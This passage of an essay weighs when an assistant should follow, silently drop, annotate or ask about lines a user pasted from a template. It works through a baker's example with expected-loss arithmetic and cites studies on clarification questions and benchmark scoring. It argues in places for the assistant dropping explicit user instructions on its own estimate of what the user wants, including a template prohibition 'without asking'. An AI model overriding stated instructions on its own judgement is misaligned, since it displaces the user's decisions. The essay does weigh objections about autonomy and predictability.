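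Newer models ask more, but when they don't ask, they rarely mention an assumption. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the main thing referred to from each of 142 factual questions. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7 percent of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the complete questions. Only 5.7 percent of the answers to incomplete questions first stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing.

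The setup may have discouraged notes, because the system prompt called for concise answers and the models did little or no reasoning before answering. Still, for the baker's word count, dropping the line and adding a note had the least downside of the choices, but these models seldom did anything like it.

One reason may be that popular tests don't reward asking. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines BFCL, a benchmark for models that use software tools. Two of its four multi-turn categories include a point where the model lacks information it needs, such as which stock to buy, and is supposed to ask for it. The scoring program skips that point. The scripted user never answers questions, so a model that asks again later can fail the whole task, while one that guesses may pass.

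Liu and Han compared 223 of these incomplete requests with complete versions of the same requests. A model would score 100 if it acted on every complete request and held back on every incomplete one, and 50 if it always acted or always asked. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 80.7. It attempted the action on 83.4 percent of complete requests and held back on 78.0 percent of incomplete ones. The benchmark's official score ranked it sixth on the same items. Adding one line that told GPT-5.4 to act without asking raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but didn't measurably improve its decisions about when to act.

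#### Asking too much and too little

Simply telling a model to ask is a poor solution. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) found that even strong models made opposite mistakes on long tasks. Among attempts in which the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent, and Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent. The most common fault overall was poor questions, mainly because agents packed several questions into one. An assistant would make the same mistake if it asked the baker about length, headings, tone and format in a single sentence.

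Training seems to work better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95 percent of the time across vague and clear ones. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) has a model write programs under different possible answers to a question, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. An assistant could similarly consider how the result would change without a copied line. If the baker's page would have come to about 2,000 words anyway, the assistant wouldn't need to ask.

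In real use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the figures don't show that it asks only when it should.

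All of this research concerns requests that are vague or incomplete. A pasted template may instead contain too much, and every line of it can be clear. A model that detects a missing stock name may not flag a request for seven headings. Asking about a copied line is therefore probably harder than these tests suggest, because the assistant first has to recognize that a clear instruction may not be what the user meant.

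### How users respond

People seem to like sensible questions, but the questions can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a smart lock might suit someone's preference for installing it themselves but arrive after the deadline.

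| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision a question had covered. They accepted 60 percent of the assistant's answers with such a mistake, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question can make that part of the task feel settled. But the assistant also tailored its answers to what people had told it, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the question itself.

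The result supports assigning a small loss to asking, since only 17 percent of those who answered questions thought they took extra effort. But it also suggests that being asked a question can make people more likely to accept flawed work. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the baker's page contains some other mistake, and that missing it would mean a loss of 5. If a question makes her 13 percentage points more likely to accept the page anyway, it adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 5, or 0.13, to the expected loss from asking. That slightly strengthens the case for a note about the word count and makes almost no difference to the decision about the liability clause. An assistant that asks about length should still check the allergens itself.

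Assistants can write too many notes and ask too many questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), language agents turned engineering briefs into specifications. The agents noted an assumption in five of the six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones. Only about one in five specifications with such a note was wrong, and a user who learns that most notes are harmless may stop reading them. The agents also asked 45 questions on briefs that already contained everything they needed.

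In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it if refusals were infrequent, but not if they were frequent. This is only a hint that notes about dropped lines work best when they are rare, because dropping a line is much milder than refusing to answer. But it fits the calculation, in which a line that the user almost certainly doesn't want deserves no note.

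The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that good questions in software tasks tend to be about behaviour people can observe, at a suitable technical level. The baker may have no opinion on whether her database should store prices as whole numbers of cents, but she can easily say whether a €4.50 loaf should cost €4.05 after the discount. Similarly, for a contract she hasn't read, "If a delivery makes someone ill, have you agreed with the café who pays?" is a better question than "Do you endorse clause 14?"

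### Objections to second-guessing

#### Autonomy

The baker's message contains a request for 2,000 words, and an assistant that writes 500 has arguably replaced her judgement with its own. People may find that patronising, even if the note explains it politely.

The objection applies strongly to dropping lines silently, but less to dropping them with a note or asking about them, because a note or a question leaves the decision with the user. An assistant that follows all of the consultant's lines may be respecting the consultant's wishes instead of hers. If she replies that she does want 2,000 words, the assistant should write them without arguing. It should also respect a decision to rely on an expert, since some people choose a template because they trust its author.

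Part of the objection still holds, though. The assistant has to estimate what the baker wants, and much of its evidence is its own idea of a good bakery website. If she wants to publish a long history of rye, the assistant will think she forgot to delete a line. The more unusual her wishes are, the more often the assistant will get them wrong, so people with unusual wishes lose the most when it writes for the average customer.

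The assistant may also doubt the lines that make its work harder and accept those that make it easier. One way to check for this is to see whether it questions "do not write explanations", which saves effort, as readily as "write 2,000 words", which takes more.

#### Predictability

A tool that follows some lines and not others is harder to test. In introducing Claude's constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's behaviour "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It also says that such rules can work badly in unanticipated situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. It generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement.

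For automated use, the objection should normally hold, since developers have usually tested their prompts. There may be nobody to read a note, and a question in the middle of the output could break the program. If the developer wants a line with probability 0.95, following it silently has an expected loss of 0.25 under the same assumptions as before, the lowest of any option.

Literal behaviour is predictable only to someone who knows what the instructions are, and a person typing into a chat window may not. The baker never noticed the 2,000-word instruction, so a long article would surprise her more than a short one. If she wants every line followed, she can type "follow this template exactly", and the assistant should do so. The same sentence inside the template would be much weaker evidence of what she wants, because she may have copied it without noticing too.

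#### Careful writers

An engineer who types twenty precise requirements could reasonably resent an assistant that treats precision as a sign of copying. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that she copied a line, and drops it with a note. If the probability that she wants the line is actually 0.88, dropping it has an expected loss of 3.0, compared with 0.6 for following it.

Using the same numbers, with a probability of 0.22 for a copied line and 0.88 for a typed one, the assistant should drop the line with a note only if it is more than about 95 percent sure that the user copied it. Below that, asking is the better choice. An unfilled [TOPIC] might justify 95 percent confidence, but formal prose followed by "thx" wouldn't.

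Repeated questions would also burden users, and those who write carefully or work in a second language would get more of them. So the assistant shouldn't ask the engineer about each of her twenty requirements. If they fit the task and one another, it can follow them all. If it is still unsure, it can ask once whether the figures are fixed and remember the answer for the rest of the project.

### Prohibitions and safety limits

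The assistant should be much slower to drop a line that prevents serious harm than one that sets a style. Suppose the baker's email assistant has a copied rule, "Never email customers directly. Save a draft instead." If she doesn't want the rule, following it causes a loss of perhaps 1, because she has to press "send" herself. If she does want it, an email to the wrong customer might cause a loss of 100. Even if the probability that she wants the rule is only 0.22, the expected loss is 0.78 from following it, 1 from asking and about 22 from dropping it. A note afterwards wouldn't reduce the loss from dropping it, because she can't unsend the email.

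Treating such lines strictly should rarely interfere with the work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, so the share may be higher in other work. Anthropic reserves fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours and relies on judgement for most others. The same division makes sense for copied lines.

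The word "never" isn't a reliable guide to which lines need this protection. An assistant that breaks "Never use bullet points" does little damage, but one that ignores "Include the allergen warning" could put a customer in hospital. Some prohibitions are themselves dangerous, such as the virtual-doctor template's ban on anything beyond a diagnosis and treatment plan. If a user of that template describes a severe headache, the assistant should drop the ban without asking and first tell her when to call an ambulance.
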